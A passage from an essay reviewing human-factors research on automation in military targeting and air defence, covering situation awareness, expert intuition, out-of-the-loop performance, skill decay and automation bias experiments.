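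These figures describe how officers decided but do not measure how often they were right, and again they come largely from memory. Matching also depends on the features the system displays. If one is wrong or out of date, a skilled officer will misread the situation just as quickly.

### Where Klein and Endsley differ

In both Klein's model and Endsley's, people do most of the work before choosing an action and rely on knowledge they have built up over years. The expectations in Klein's model are close to what Endsley calls projection, and the cues that people pick out when they recognize a situation guide their perception.

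Endsley's model separates the decision from awareness, but in Klein's model a typical action comes to mind along with the understanding of the situation. An officer who recognises an attack has already thought of firing and only has to consider whether there is a reason not to. Klein's model seems to describe decisions made in seconds more accurately, but it makes a failure of awareness harder to tell from a bad decision.

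Klein's experts may also know more than they can report. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses who could detect dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers had to take them through particular cases to find the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A freeze-and-ask test such as SAGAT may therefore miss part of what an expert uses.

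Klein also criticized the idea that people start with data and turn it into information, then knowledge, then understanding, and he cited Endsley as an example. He argued that experts start with a hunch about the situation, which determines which data are worth having. But Endsley doesn't treat her levels as a one-way sequence either, so they disagree less on this point than Klein's criticism suggests.

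### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how often intuition goes wrong, so he was an unlikely co-author for Klein. The two spent several years trying to establish where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must contain observable cues that are reliably linked to what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

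Firefighting meets both conditions. A weakened floor gives signs before it collapses, and an officer who misjudges a fire usually finds out within minutes. Long-range political forecasting meets neither, and experts do no better at it than people who read the newspapers. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is skilled, because a lucky guess feels the same to the person making it.

Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker as activities that are uncertain but have regular cues, so good moves improve the odds. That is reasonable for warfare as a whole, but they also say that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, so skill in targeting has to be judged task by task.

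Finding a missile launcher in an aerial photograph looks like a task people can master, because launchers have stable shapes and later photographs or reports from the ground can show whether the interpreter was right. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise, and intelligence analysts among those whose experienced members perform poorly.

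Judging who is inside a building, or what they intend, is more like the analysts' work. The cues are weaker, and the feedback is worse still. A man carrying boxes at night may be moving rockets or food. A drone can film a roof falling in, but news of who was underneath may take weeks and may go to a different office. If a unit records everyone it kills as a fighter unless somebody proves otherwise, its analysts will see their judgements confirmed whether they are right or not. Kahneman and Klein give a medical example of misleading feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor was proud of predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but he was giving them the disease by examining their tongues without washing his hands.

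Air-defence crews have a different problem. They learn fairly soon whether an aircraft was hostile, but most crews meet very few real attackers. The patterns they recognise therefore come mainly from exercises, and they may thoroughly learn cues that work only in exercises.

### How information technology can disable expertise

Klein wrote the Air Force report when the American military was enthusiastic about "information dominance", the idea of beating an enemy by collecting and processing information better. He warned that the technology might make commanders worse. He named six barriers to expertise: too much data, preprocessed data, rigid procedures, compulsory formal analysis, a passive role for the user, and displays that hide the big picture.

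Processed data are a problem because experts build their understanding partly by handling the raw data. Klein's team spoke to veteran weapons directors on AWACS aircraft, the flying radar stations that guide fighters. In earlier jobs on the ground, they had marked targets on the radar screen with grease pencils. They felt they had understood the situation better then than they did now, with computers that tagged the aircraft for them. These are recollections, and they may reflect fondness for the tools the directors learned on.

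A study of weather forecasters gives firmer support. The most skilled sometimes plotted data by hand because the computer's maps were too coarse to show small local features. They preferred to start a shift by looking back over several hours of data and forming their own picture before getting a briefing or reading a computer-generated report. The forecasting system that the US Air Force required helped novices produce mediocre forecasts but hindered experts. An organisation with many novices might sensibly accept that trade-off.

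Klein worried most that commanders who only receive data would become passive and stop searching for it. He borrowed a case from the neurologist Oliver Sacks, about a man who regained his sight after some forty-five years of near-blindness. The man could see shapes and colours, but he did not look at things unless someone told him to. The case is an analogy and provides no evidence about commanders.

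Displays can hide the larger picture by crowding the screen or by failing to highlight a change in a value. Klein also doubted that better information would make commanders more certain. When ships acquired radar, captains used it to sail faster, and accidents stayed at about the same level. A commander who once needed an hour to reach 70% confidence and now needs thirty minutes will probably decide after thirty minutes.

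### A ranked list of targets

Suppose software gives a targeting officer a list of forty buildings, each with a score and the label "weapons store". The officer has not watched lorries come and go, or seen which signals the software relied on. Someone who had worked out from such signs that a building held weapons would expect guards and night deliveries but not children in the yard, and would look again if children appeared. A score of 0.91 doesn't give the officer those expectations, so the officer is less likely to be surprised.

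The list also makes satisficing, or taking the first workable option, less safe. Klein's experts can usually rely on it because the option comes from their own experience. Here the option comes from software, so an officer who checks only that the top building looks plausible is taking the same shortcut without the experience that made it safe.

Dividing the work makes this worse. In the air campaigns Klein describes, one group updates the list of proposed targets, another ranks it, a third assigns aircraft and a fourth writes the orders. Each group can do its part by following procedure, but possibly nobody understands what the finished order means for the war. If software takes over the first two jobs, fewer people are left who might notice something odd.

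Ranking can still be useful. Klein accepted that careful comparison works better when people have plenty of time, lack experience, work from abstract data or have to justify the choice to others. A headquarters planning tomorrow's strikes meets most of these conditions. It can use a ranked list to decide where to look first, as long as somebody then examines the evidence for each building. An air-defence crew with three minutes is much less able to examine the evidence behind a ranking.

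### Algorithms against experts

Defenders of such software can reasonably reply that experts are often less accurate than a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies comparing the two, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were more accurate in only 8. Formulas do well when cues are weak because they detect faint regularities and apply them consistently, while a person may judge the same case differently from one day to the next. Judging who is in a building is a task with weak cues. If officers have no real skill at it, hiding the raw data from them may do little harm.

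I̵t is also true that an algorithm needs certain conditions.

Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for using a formula to make judgments: confidence that it uses the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a large set of similar cases, enough benefit to justify building it, and little chance that changing circumstances will make it obsolete. Lending meets these conditions fairly well, because a bank eventually learns who repaid. Using software to find missile launchers in photographs can meet them too, if analysts have labelled enough pictures correctly.

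Predictions of who is in a building mostly can't be checked against reliable outcomes. If the army seldom finds out who was there, the software has no more to learn from than the officer did, and if the records count every death as a fighter's, the software will learn that error and repeat it consistently. The enemy also changes its habits once it learns what draws fire. The 136 studies therefore support using an algorithm where someone has checked its results against the truth, but provide little evidence about targeting where nobody has. An army that carefully recorded whom it hit could build better software, and its officers could learn from the same records.

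Kahneman and Klein agreed that people should keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgement, but they noted that operators tend to become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge.

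## What happens to awareness and skill when a machine does the task

The worry that people grow passive once a machine is in charge predates modern algorithms. Its classic statement, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is about factories and power stations. Bainbridge pointed out that engineers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those same operators the tasks that the engineers couldn't automate. These tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge thought automation left people badly placed to do either.

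### Watching and taking over

Vigilance studies had shown by 1950 that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. A plant can add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. It can also make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Checking the machine's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because the computer decides faster than a person and considers more factors, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company automated the decision because it did not trust human judgement, it now relies on that same judgement to overrule the computer.

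An operator who takes over from a machine needs skill that watching it does not maintain. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with few actions and little overshoot, while a novice corrects too far one way and then the other. Bainbridge argued that such skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform much like a novice when taking over. Operators also tend to take over when something is already going wrong and the task requires more skill than usual.

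Operators also need to know what state the process is in. On manually controlled plants, some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In the earlier example, an air-defence officer whose automatic system fails with an unknown aircraft 30 miles out has at most 3 minutes and 20 seconds to do the same.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. Many of the people then supervising automated plants had once run them by hand, and they relied on knowledge that their successors would have no chance to build. Written procedures could not replace that knowledge because they never cover every fault. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves, a complaint that critics later made about the training of Patriot missile crews. The most reliable systems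 might need the most spending on training because their operators hardly ever have to step in.

*Ironies of Automation* contains few measurements. Experiments supported its claim about attention, but much of the rest was inferred from how skill and memory work.

### How operators fall out of the loop

This is the out-of-the-loop problem. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) traces it to lapses in vigilance, a change from active to passive processing, and changes in the feedback the operator receives.

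Vigilance includes Bainbridge's half hour, but also the sensible-looking decision to attend to something else because the machine has always coped.

Passive processing is less obvious. An operator who classifies a track unaided has to combine its speed, altitude and course, and understands the track better as a result. If a machine has already labeled the track "hostile", the operator can agree without doing that work. Memory researchers have found something similar, called the generation effect, in which people remember words better if they produced them than if they read them.

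Operators lose feedback when a machine masks the signs of a problem. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the aircraft pulling to one side, but the crew did not realise what was happening until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The jet then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

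The causes need different remedies. Shorter watches may help with vigilance, and a better display may help with lost feedback, but neither makes the operator think the problem through.

In 1995 Endsley and a colleague ran an experiment that helps separate the causes. People made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey under one of five arrangements. In one, they decided alone. In the other four, an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, did progressively more: it recommended a choice, carried out its choice if the person agreed (roughly a human in the loop), carried it out unless the person objected (roughly a human on the loop), or decided everything itself. Then the expert system failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

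After the automation failed, people who had worked under full automation were slower to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation. When asked about the situation, people who had worked under automation knew the basic facts (Endsley's "perception") about as well as anyone else, but they had a poorer grasp of what the facts meant (her "comprehension").

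That result points to passive processing as the main cause, as Endsley also concluded, because people whose attention had simply lapsed should have missed the facts as well. An operator in this state is hard to spot because they can still answer simple questions about what is on the screen. However, the measured effect was a delay in a laboratory task, and a delay matters much more to an air-defence crew than to a headquarters planning tomorrow's strikes.

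### Which part of the task to hand over

Endsley's next large experiment complicated the previous findings. She and David Kaber published it as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), and they appear to have outlined the same experiment two years earlier.

Kaber and Endsley had thirty students watch coloured boxes of different sizes drift towards the centre of a screen. The students earned points for eliminating a box and lost points if it reached the centre. They couldn't eliminate every box, so they had to choose which ones to target. The work consisted of monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out, and the study divided these jobs between person and computer in ten ways. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials the automation cut out three times, for a minute each, and in the other two the screen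 froze three times for questions about the situation.

While the automation worked, students got through the most boxes when the computer only carried out their choices. Performance was worse when the student and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. The students seem to have spent time considering the computer's suggestions when they could have been acting.

Students recovered most slowly from a failure if they had been lining up boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought these students had been concentrating on future boxes and paying too little attention to the present. An officer who approves a queue of twenty targets and then turns to the next twenty could have the same problem if something changes at the third target.

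The awareness results were the opposite of those from 1995. Students understood the situation better when the computer selected options for them or shared the selection with them. This is probably because the box task overloaded them, so handing over the choices gave them time to look around, and they had nothing else to do with that time.

In real work, there is usually something else to do. A headquarters that saves an hour by automating target selection may use the hour to examine each target more closely, or to process three times as many. The box experiment supports optimism only if the hour goes to examining each target more closely.

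Operators also don't necessarily use the time that automation frees in the way a designer expects. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (Hancock, 2014), twelve professional pilots flew a simulator in which they tracked, monitored and attacked targets. The pilots did the tracking and monitoring themselves. For the attack, the computer did nothing, located and identified the target, or carried out the whole attack, including firing the weapon. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when the computer did only part of the attack, even though full automation should have left them the most attention for monitoring. The sample was small, but the task is closer to military work than a task with coloured boxes is.

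### The lumberjack effect

Individual experiments disagree partly because they are small. A 2014 analysis that pooled 18 of them found that more automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, whose group did the analysis, call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect" (the higher the tree, the harder it falls) and defend the result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" is the degree of automation, which rises when a machine does more within a stage of the task or takes over later stages, closer to the final action.

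The effect sizes in the original papers were too patchy to combine in the usual way, so the group ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and ranked the results by which differences were statistically significant. It then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from +1 (each step up in automation goes with a higher result) to −1 (each step up goes with a lower result).

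| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people take over from a failed machine | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. In nine experiments on how well people took over from the machine, more automation made them worse at it in five, made no difference in three and made them better in one. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

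Another weakness of the awareness figure is that the meta-analysis counted some of the operators' errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness where researchers had not questioned them directly. Flach's complaint about circular explanations applies to that part of the evidence, but not to the figure for taking over, which measures performance rather than what people knew.

Losses grew most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The proposed explanation is that people who still have to choose an action keep thinking about what the situation means.

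If that is right, it matters a great deal for targeting software, because a map that marks possible launchers is on one side of the line and a screen that proposes which one to strike, with which weapon, is on the other. But the −0.90 is less solid than it looks because, going by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured how people performed after taking over. Two strong results in the same direction justify caution about crossing the line, but they can't establish how large the loss would be in other settings.

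The pooled 2014 results also show no safe intermediate level of automation, and each step up seems to add some risk. This counts against the popular compromise of intermediate automation, which seemed after the 1995 experiment to offer most of the benefit without the drawbacks.

### Nuclear crews who kept the picture

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would carry over to professionals doing complicated work. They had argued in an earlier exchange that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers should study complex ones directly instead of extrapolating from simple tasks.

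In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then looked for the trade-off in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of computer help. More automation did not reduce their workload or make them worse at handling a failure, and their situation awareness went up.

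Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The automation never failed. The computer guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve that did not close. A guide that keeps working might well help people deal with a broken valve.
- The awareness measure asked crews which readings were important, and not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open.
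- The operators' own ratings did show them feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these little weight.
- Only eight crews took part in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failure.

The first objection is the weakest in practice. Operators seldom care whether a fault is in the software or the equipment underneath it. Endsley, who agreed with the other four objections, accepted the stuck valve as a fair example of what goes wrong in real plants. An air-defence crew has much the same problem when its display works but a friendly aircraft's transponder is broken.

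The sample was small, so we can't conclude much from the missing effect on failures. Sample size explains the awareness result less easily, because having too few crews would normally hide a difference, and this one was statistically significant in the opposite direction. The remaining explanation is the measure, and Wickens and colleagues have a strong case for it. Knowing which readings matter comes largely from training, but in an emergency a crew needs to know that the pressure has just dropped.

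Self-ratings usually miss a loss of awareness, but these operators did report feeling out of the loop. Even so, the crews handled the valve no worse.

Wickens and colleagues accept that professionals have been studied too little, and call it an open question how far the trade-off applies to complex work. That seems right. The nuclear study shows that automation does not always produce the trade-off, but it doesn't show that experience protects people from it, particularly as the crews had a checklist and few competing tasks.

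Ship operators who rely on automation can be surprised by an emergency and still prevent an accident. In dynamic positioning, a computer runs a vessel's engines and thrusters to hold it in place, for example beside an oil platform. For *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making*, Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 13 experienced operators about 24 emergencies. The operators had expected only 5 of the emergencies and identified the original cause in time in only 10. However, they realised that something was wrong in 19 and prevented an accident in all 24.

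The perfect record is to be expected, because the researchers studied only emergencies that ended in recovery. The interviews do show that an operator can act well without knowing what has broken. If a ship is drifting towards a platform, the crew can stop it first and look for the cause later. A missile crew often doesn't have that option, because whether to shoot depends on what the object is.

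### The automation conundrum

Endsley summarized this research in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) with a general claim she calls the automation conundrum. As designers automate more of a system and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over when needed.

Figures on self-driving cars that Endsley presented the following year help to explain it. In Californian tests in 2015, the automation in Google's cars disengaged once every 1,244 miles on average. By 2017 it disengaged once every 5,596 miles. Somebody who drives 12,000 miles a year would have had to take over about ten times a year at the 2015 rate but only about twice at the 2017 rate, and so would get about a fifth of the practice as the car improved.

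The claim combines two predictions, one about the amount of automation and one about its reliability. The pooled experiments support the prediction about amount on average, with many exceptions. They did not test the prediction about reliability. Evidence for that comes more from research on complacency, which examines how often people check a machine they have learned to rely on.

The operator's other activities seem to matter as much as either. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, compared cars that only keep their distance from the vehicle ahead with cars that also steer. With both kinds of car, awareness was worse than in manual driving when drivers were busy with something other than driving. Cars that also steer give drivers more opportunity to do other things. However, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially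 Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on how partial automation affects workload and glances away from the road as mixed.

So the conundrum is better read as a tendency than as a law. Even when it holds, a more reliable machine can make the whole system safer. Suppose software mislabels 100 objects in 10,000 and an attentive operator catches 80 of the errors, which leaves 20. A better version mislabels only 10, but the operator has stopped looking carefully and catches 3, which leaves 7. The share of errors the operator catches falls from 80% to 30%, but the number that get through still falls by nearly two-thirds.

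Now suppose the army takes the better version to a new war, where the buildings look different and the enemy has learned to use decoys. The software goes back to making 100 errors in 10,000. The operator still catches only three in ten, so 70 get through, more than three times as many as with the old software. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the conundrum. An operator's inattention does little harm while the machine performs as it did in testing, and a lot when conditions change. Conditions change more in war than in most activities, and an enemy has every reason to look for the cases that the software gets wrong.

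### How skill fades

Operators can lose awareness within a single watch, but they lose skill over months or years, and a good briefing won't restore it. The best measurements come from airline pilots, who have worked with autopilots for decades and whom researchers can test in realistic simulators.

In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these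 tasks.

In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found more damage to manual skill. They had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The two studies disagree about how well manual flying survives, perhaps because a precise approach reveals small errors that a general competence check would allow. Neither study followed the same pilots over time, so both infer decay by comparing pilots or skills.

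The first study is more worrying for targeting. Officers who work with ranked lists have little manual skill to lose, because clicking a mouse takes no practice. But they could lose the ability to work out from pictures and signals what a building is for, and the pilots had trouble with that sort of thinking.

Colonoscopy is closer to the work of an image analyst. A doctor searches video of the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They looked only at procedures done without the AI, and compared the three months before it was introduced with the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

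A fall of six percentage points in a few months would be alarmingly fast, and lost skill may not explain all of it. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, which is also below the level before the AI was introduced. If the AI helps at all, that suggests either that the doctors had declined even with its support or that adenomas had become rarer among the patients. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less hard because they were used to waiting for the AI's marker. Adenomas would still be missed, but the problem would be easier to reverse.

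### What researchers have measured in soldiers

Very little of this evidence comes from military personnel. One of the 18 pooled experiments recruited six US Air Force personnel, all new to the task of planning routes for drones. When the automation was unreliable, they tended to be slower with more of it, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. Hancock's pilots attacked simulated targets, but the published summary describes them only as professionals. Klein's AWACS weapons directors were military specialists, but they offered only recollections.

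Most writing about gradual skill loss in the military relies on argument rather than testing. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2013 of "moral deskilling". She reasoned that soldiers need practice to judge well when force is justified, so an army that leaves those judgements to machines may end up with people who make them badly. More recent work extends the concern to intelligence analysts and political leaders who use AI advice when deciding whether to go to war. Its proposed remedies are courses in how the software works, role-playing exercises and a routine duty to challenge recommendations. The concern is reasonable, but it isn't based on tests of analysts before and after they began using the software.

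How far the civilian findings apply depends on the task. Searching drone video for a launcher resembles searching for an adenoma because both are visual searches aided by a marker on the screen, and experts can usually find out later whether they were right. Analysts are probably vulnerable to the effect too, since it appeared in experienced doctors. Judging whether a strike is worth the likely civilian deaths resembles neither medicine nor flying, and nobody has a reliable way to score it, so a decline in that skill could not be measured reliably.

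The problem may be worse in the military than in medicine because soldiers change posts every few years. The Polish doctors had at least learned to find adenomas unaided, but within a decade of adopting targeting software, a headquarters could have nobody who has built a target list without it. Tests would show no decline in those officers because they would never have had the skill, and their commanders might not discover this until jamming or a cyberattack disabled the software.

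## Automation bias: omission and commission errors

An officer who has kept every skill can still fail to use it if a machine supplies the answer first. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied this problem in the 1990s, mainly in simulated cockpits, and called it automation bias. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) defined it by the errors that follow when people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning a mental shortcut they use instead of finding and weighing the information themselves.

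The errors come in two types. In an omission error, a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose a warship's software sounds an alarm when an aircraft dives towards the ship, and one aircraft descends too gradually to trigger it. The operator is relying on the alarm and doesn't read the falling altitude on the screen.

In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice even though contrary evidence is available. For example, the software might label an aircraft hostile and recommend firing while the same console shows it climbing along an airline route. The operator might fire without looking at the route, or see it and fire anyway.

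### What counts as bias

A machine's mistake and an operator's bias are separate. If the software labels an airliner hostile and the operator checks its route and holds fire, the machine was wrong but the operator was not biased.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that an error counts as automation bias only if the contrary evidence was within the operator's reach. An operator who has no route map on the console and gets no answer on the radio may fire out of ignorance. They would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. An officer with five seconds per target cannot check anything, so the fault lies with whoever set the pace.

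Following a machine against one's own judgement can be sensible. Suppose records show that the software correctly identifies 95 in 100 tracks of a certain kind and the officer only 80. If the officer can't tell which tracks the software gets wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time and accept five errors in a hundred. An investigator who looked only at those five errors would have trouble telling them from automation bias. To establish bias, researchers need to show that people failed to use better evidence than the machine's advice, or that they missed things with the machine that they would have caught without it.

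Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting the contrary evidence, from "strong" automation bias, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway. They attribute weak bias to negligence and strong bias to excessive trust. The two need different remedies, because a reminder to check the altitude won't help an operator who has already seen it and believes the software instead.

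### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, sets out the design. Eighty undergraduates did a simplified flying task in eight trials of just over eight minutes each. Keeping two symbols aligned with a joystick took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or they passed a marked point on a map.

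Half the students worked without a computer aid. The other half had one that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers told this second group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
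|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

This design addresses most explanations other than automation bias. The correct information was on the screen, the students knew it was more reliable than the aid, and the unaided group caught almost all of the same six events. Of the students who had the aid, only one followed none of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

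But the aid also raised the students' overall scores. They gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6 on the twelve events where the aid failed. At those rates, the aid would have had to fail on about one event in five before the students were better off without it, assuming they kept using it the same way and every error was equally serious.

With weapons, some errors do more harm than others. Correctly dismissing a few more flocks of birds does not make up for firing at an airliner. An armed force that judges a decision aid by total accuracy could therefore adopt one that is more accurate overall but increases the errors the force most wants to avoid.

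### Pilots and the false fire warning

Students working for course credit have little at stake, but automation can mislead professionals too. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and two colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, pilots had to deal with an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

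For the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues recruited pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights that gave them chances to make both kinds of error. At one point a message falsely reported an engine fire, and the pilots shut the engine down. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, and the pilots themselves said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to go on.

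Mosier and colleagues found that when pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues they would have expected in a real fire but that had never appeared. The pilots may have filled in the missing cues at the time or constructed a plausible story later. Either way, an honest operator can give an inquiry false evidence about what the screen showed, so investigators need the console's own recording.

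Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Perhaps they had spent more years with automation that worked. Research on monitoring reliable machines explores this possibility further.

### A second person, and being held responsible

Armed forces often respond to the risk of error by adding another person. Skitka tested this with 144 students doing a shorter version of the flying task, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

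The pairs did no better than the students working alone. Across all the groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions.

The same experiment tested three other remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must check each one. Students who had the two types of error explained to them followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. They missed just as many unannounced events, probably because they could treat an instruction as a cue to check but had no such cue when an event went unannounced.

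Adding a second person may not help because people make less effort in a group, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1989 experiment that Skitka cites, groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people did alone.

Still, the evidence that a second operator doesn't reduce automation bias is limited. A parallel NASA study also found the bias in professional crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison. The only controlled comparison therefore used students, and one member of each pair was also doing arithmetic. Both members saw the same display and used the same aid. The experiment didn't test a second officer who works from different sources and reaches a judgement before hearing the first officer's, which would be a stronger safeguard.

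Results on accountability are mixed. In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for how they used the automation, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern among students. This is a correlation, and conscientious people are probably more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation.

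Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a 2023 experiment on choosing job candidates, however, stressing people's responsibility did not make them check an AI's recommendations more thoroughly. An army should not assume that an officer who signs an approval form has looked at the evidence.

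### Why people follow the machine

Researchers have proposed several explanations for automation bias. People may be saving effort, deferring to a machine they think is superior, or treating it as a colleague who shares the responsibility. They may also look at contrary evidence without taking it in.

Students in the 1999 experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they underestimated its accuracy. They thought it was correct about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Simple faith in computers therefore doesn't explain the result well.

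The students' other questionnaire answers give some support to deference and shared responsibility as explanations. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59), and so did those who felt they could hand responsibility over to it (0.66). However, they answered after the task, when students who had relied on the aid had a reason to call it helpful.

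Skitka tried to distinguish people who don't check other information from people who check it but discount what they find. She gave 200 students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power station. In the aircraft scenario, the reader smells smoke in the cockpit. The computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students learned how reliable each source was and chose which to follow. They did this 18 times, with different reliabilities and risks.

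Skitka scored each choice +1 for the computer and −1 for the gauges. The averages in the three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, showing no overall preference for either source. Students generally chose the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mostly because people don't check the other evidence.

That is a reasonable reading, but the scenarios left out much of what makes checking hard. The experimenter had already found the contrary evidence, put it next to the computer's message and attached a percentage to it. An operator at a console has to find the evidence while doing other things, and usually has to guess how reliable it is.

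The scenarios also showed a preference for action. At the imaginary power station, students favoured the computer when it indicated a shutdown (+0.36) and the gauges when they indicated one (−0.38). In the earlier flying experiments, the aid's wrong instructions were to act when the gauges mostly implied doing nothing, so some of the commission errors may reflect a readiness to act rather than trust in the computer. The implications for air defence are unclear, since firing and holding fire can each look like the cautious choice.

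Later findings make deference less convincing as a general explanation. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in 2000 Skitka's group found only a weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and making commission errors. In a 2021 experiment, radiologists rated diagnostic advice lower if they thought it came from an AI, but still relied on it. Perhaps the first suggestion people see influences what they look for next, whatever they think of its source.

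The hardest explanation to test is that operators look at information without taking it in. A computer log can show that an operator opened the altitude display, and an eye tracker can show that the operator's gaze rested on the number, but neither shows that the operator registered it. Stopping the task and asking the operator what the altitude was, as in Endsley's freeze technique, would come closer to showing this. The pilots' false memories are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

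Each of these mechanisms probably operates in some people and tasks. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argued that the word "over-reliance" hides this variety and leads organisations to choose training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. For example, a lecture on the limits of software could help an operator who thinks it is infallible, but it will do little for one who never has time to open the second screen.

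### What makes the bias stronger

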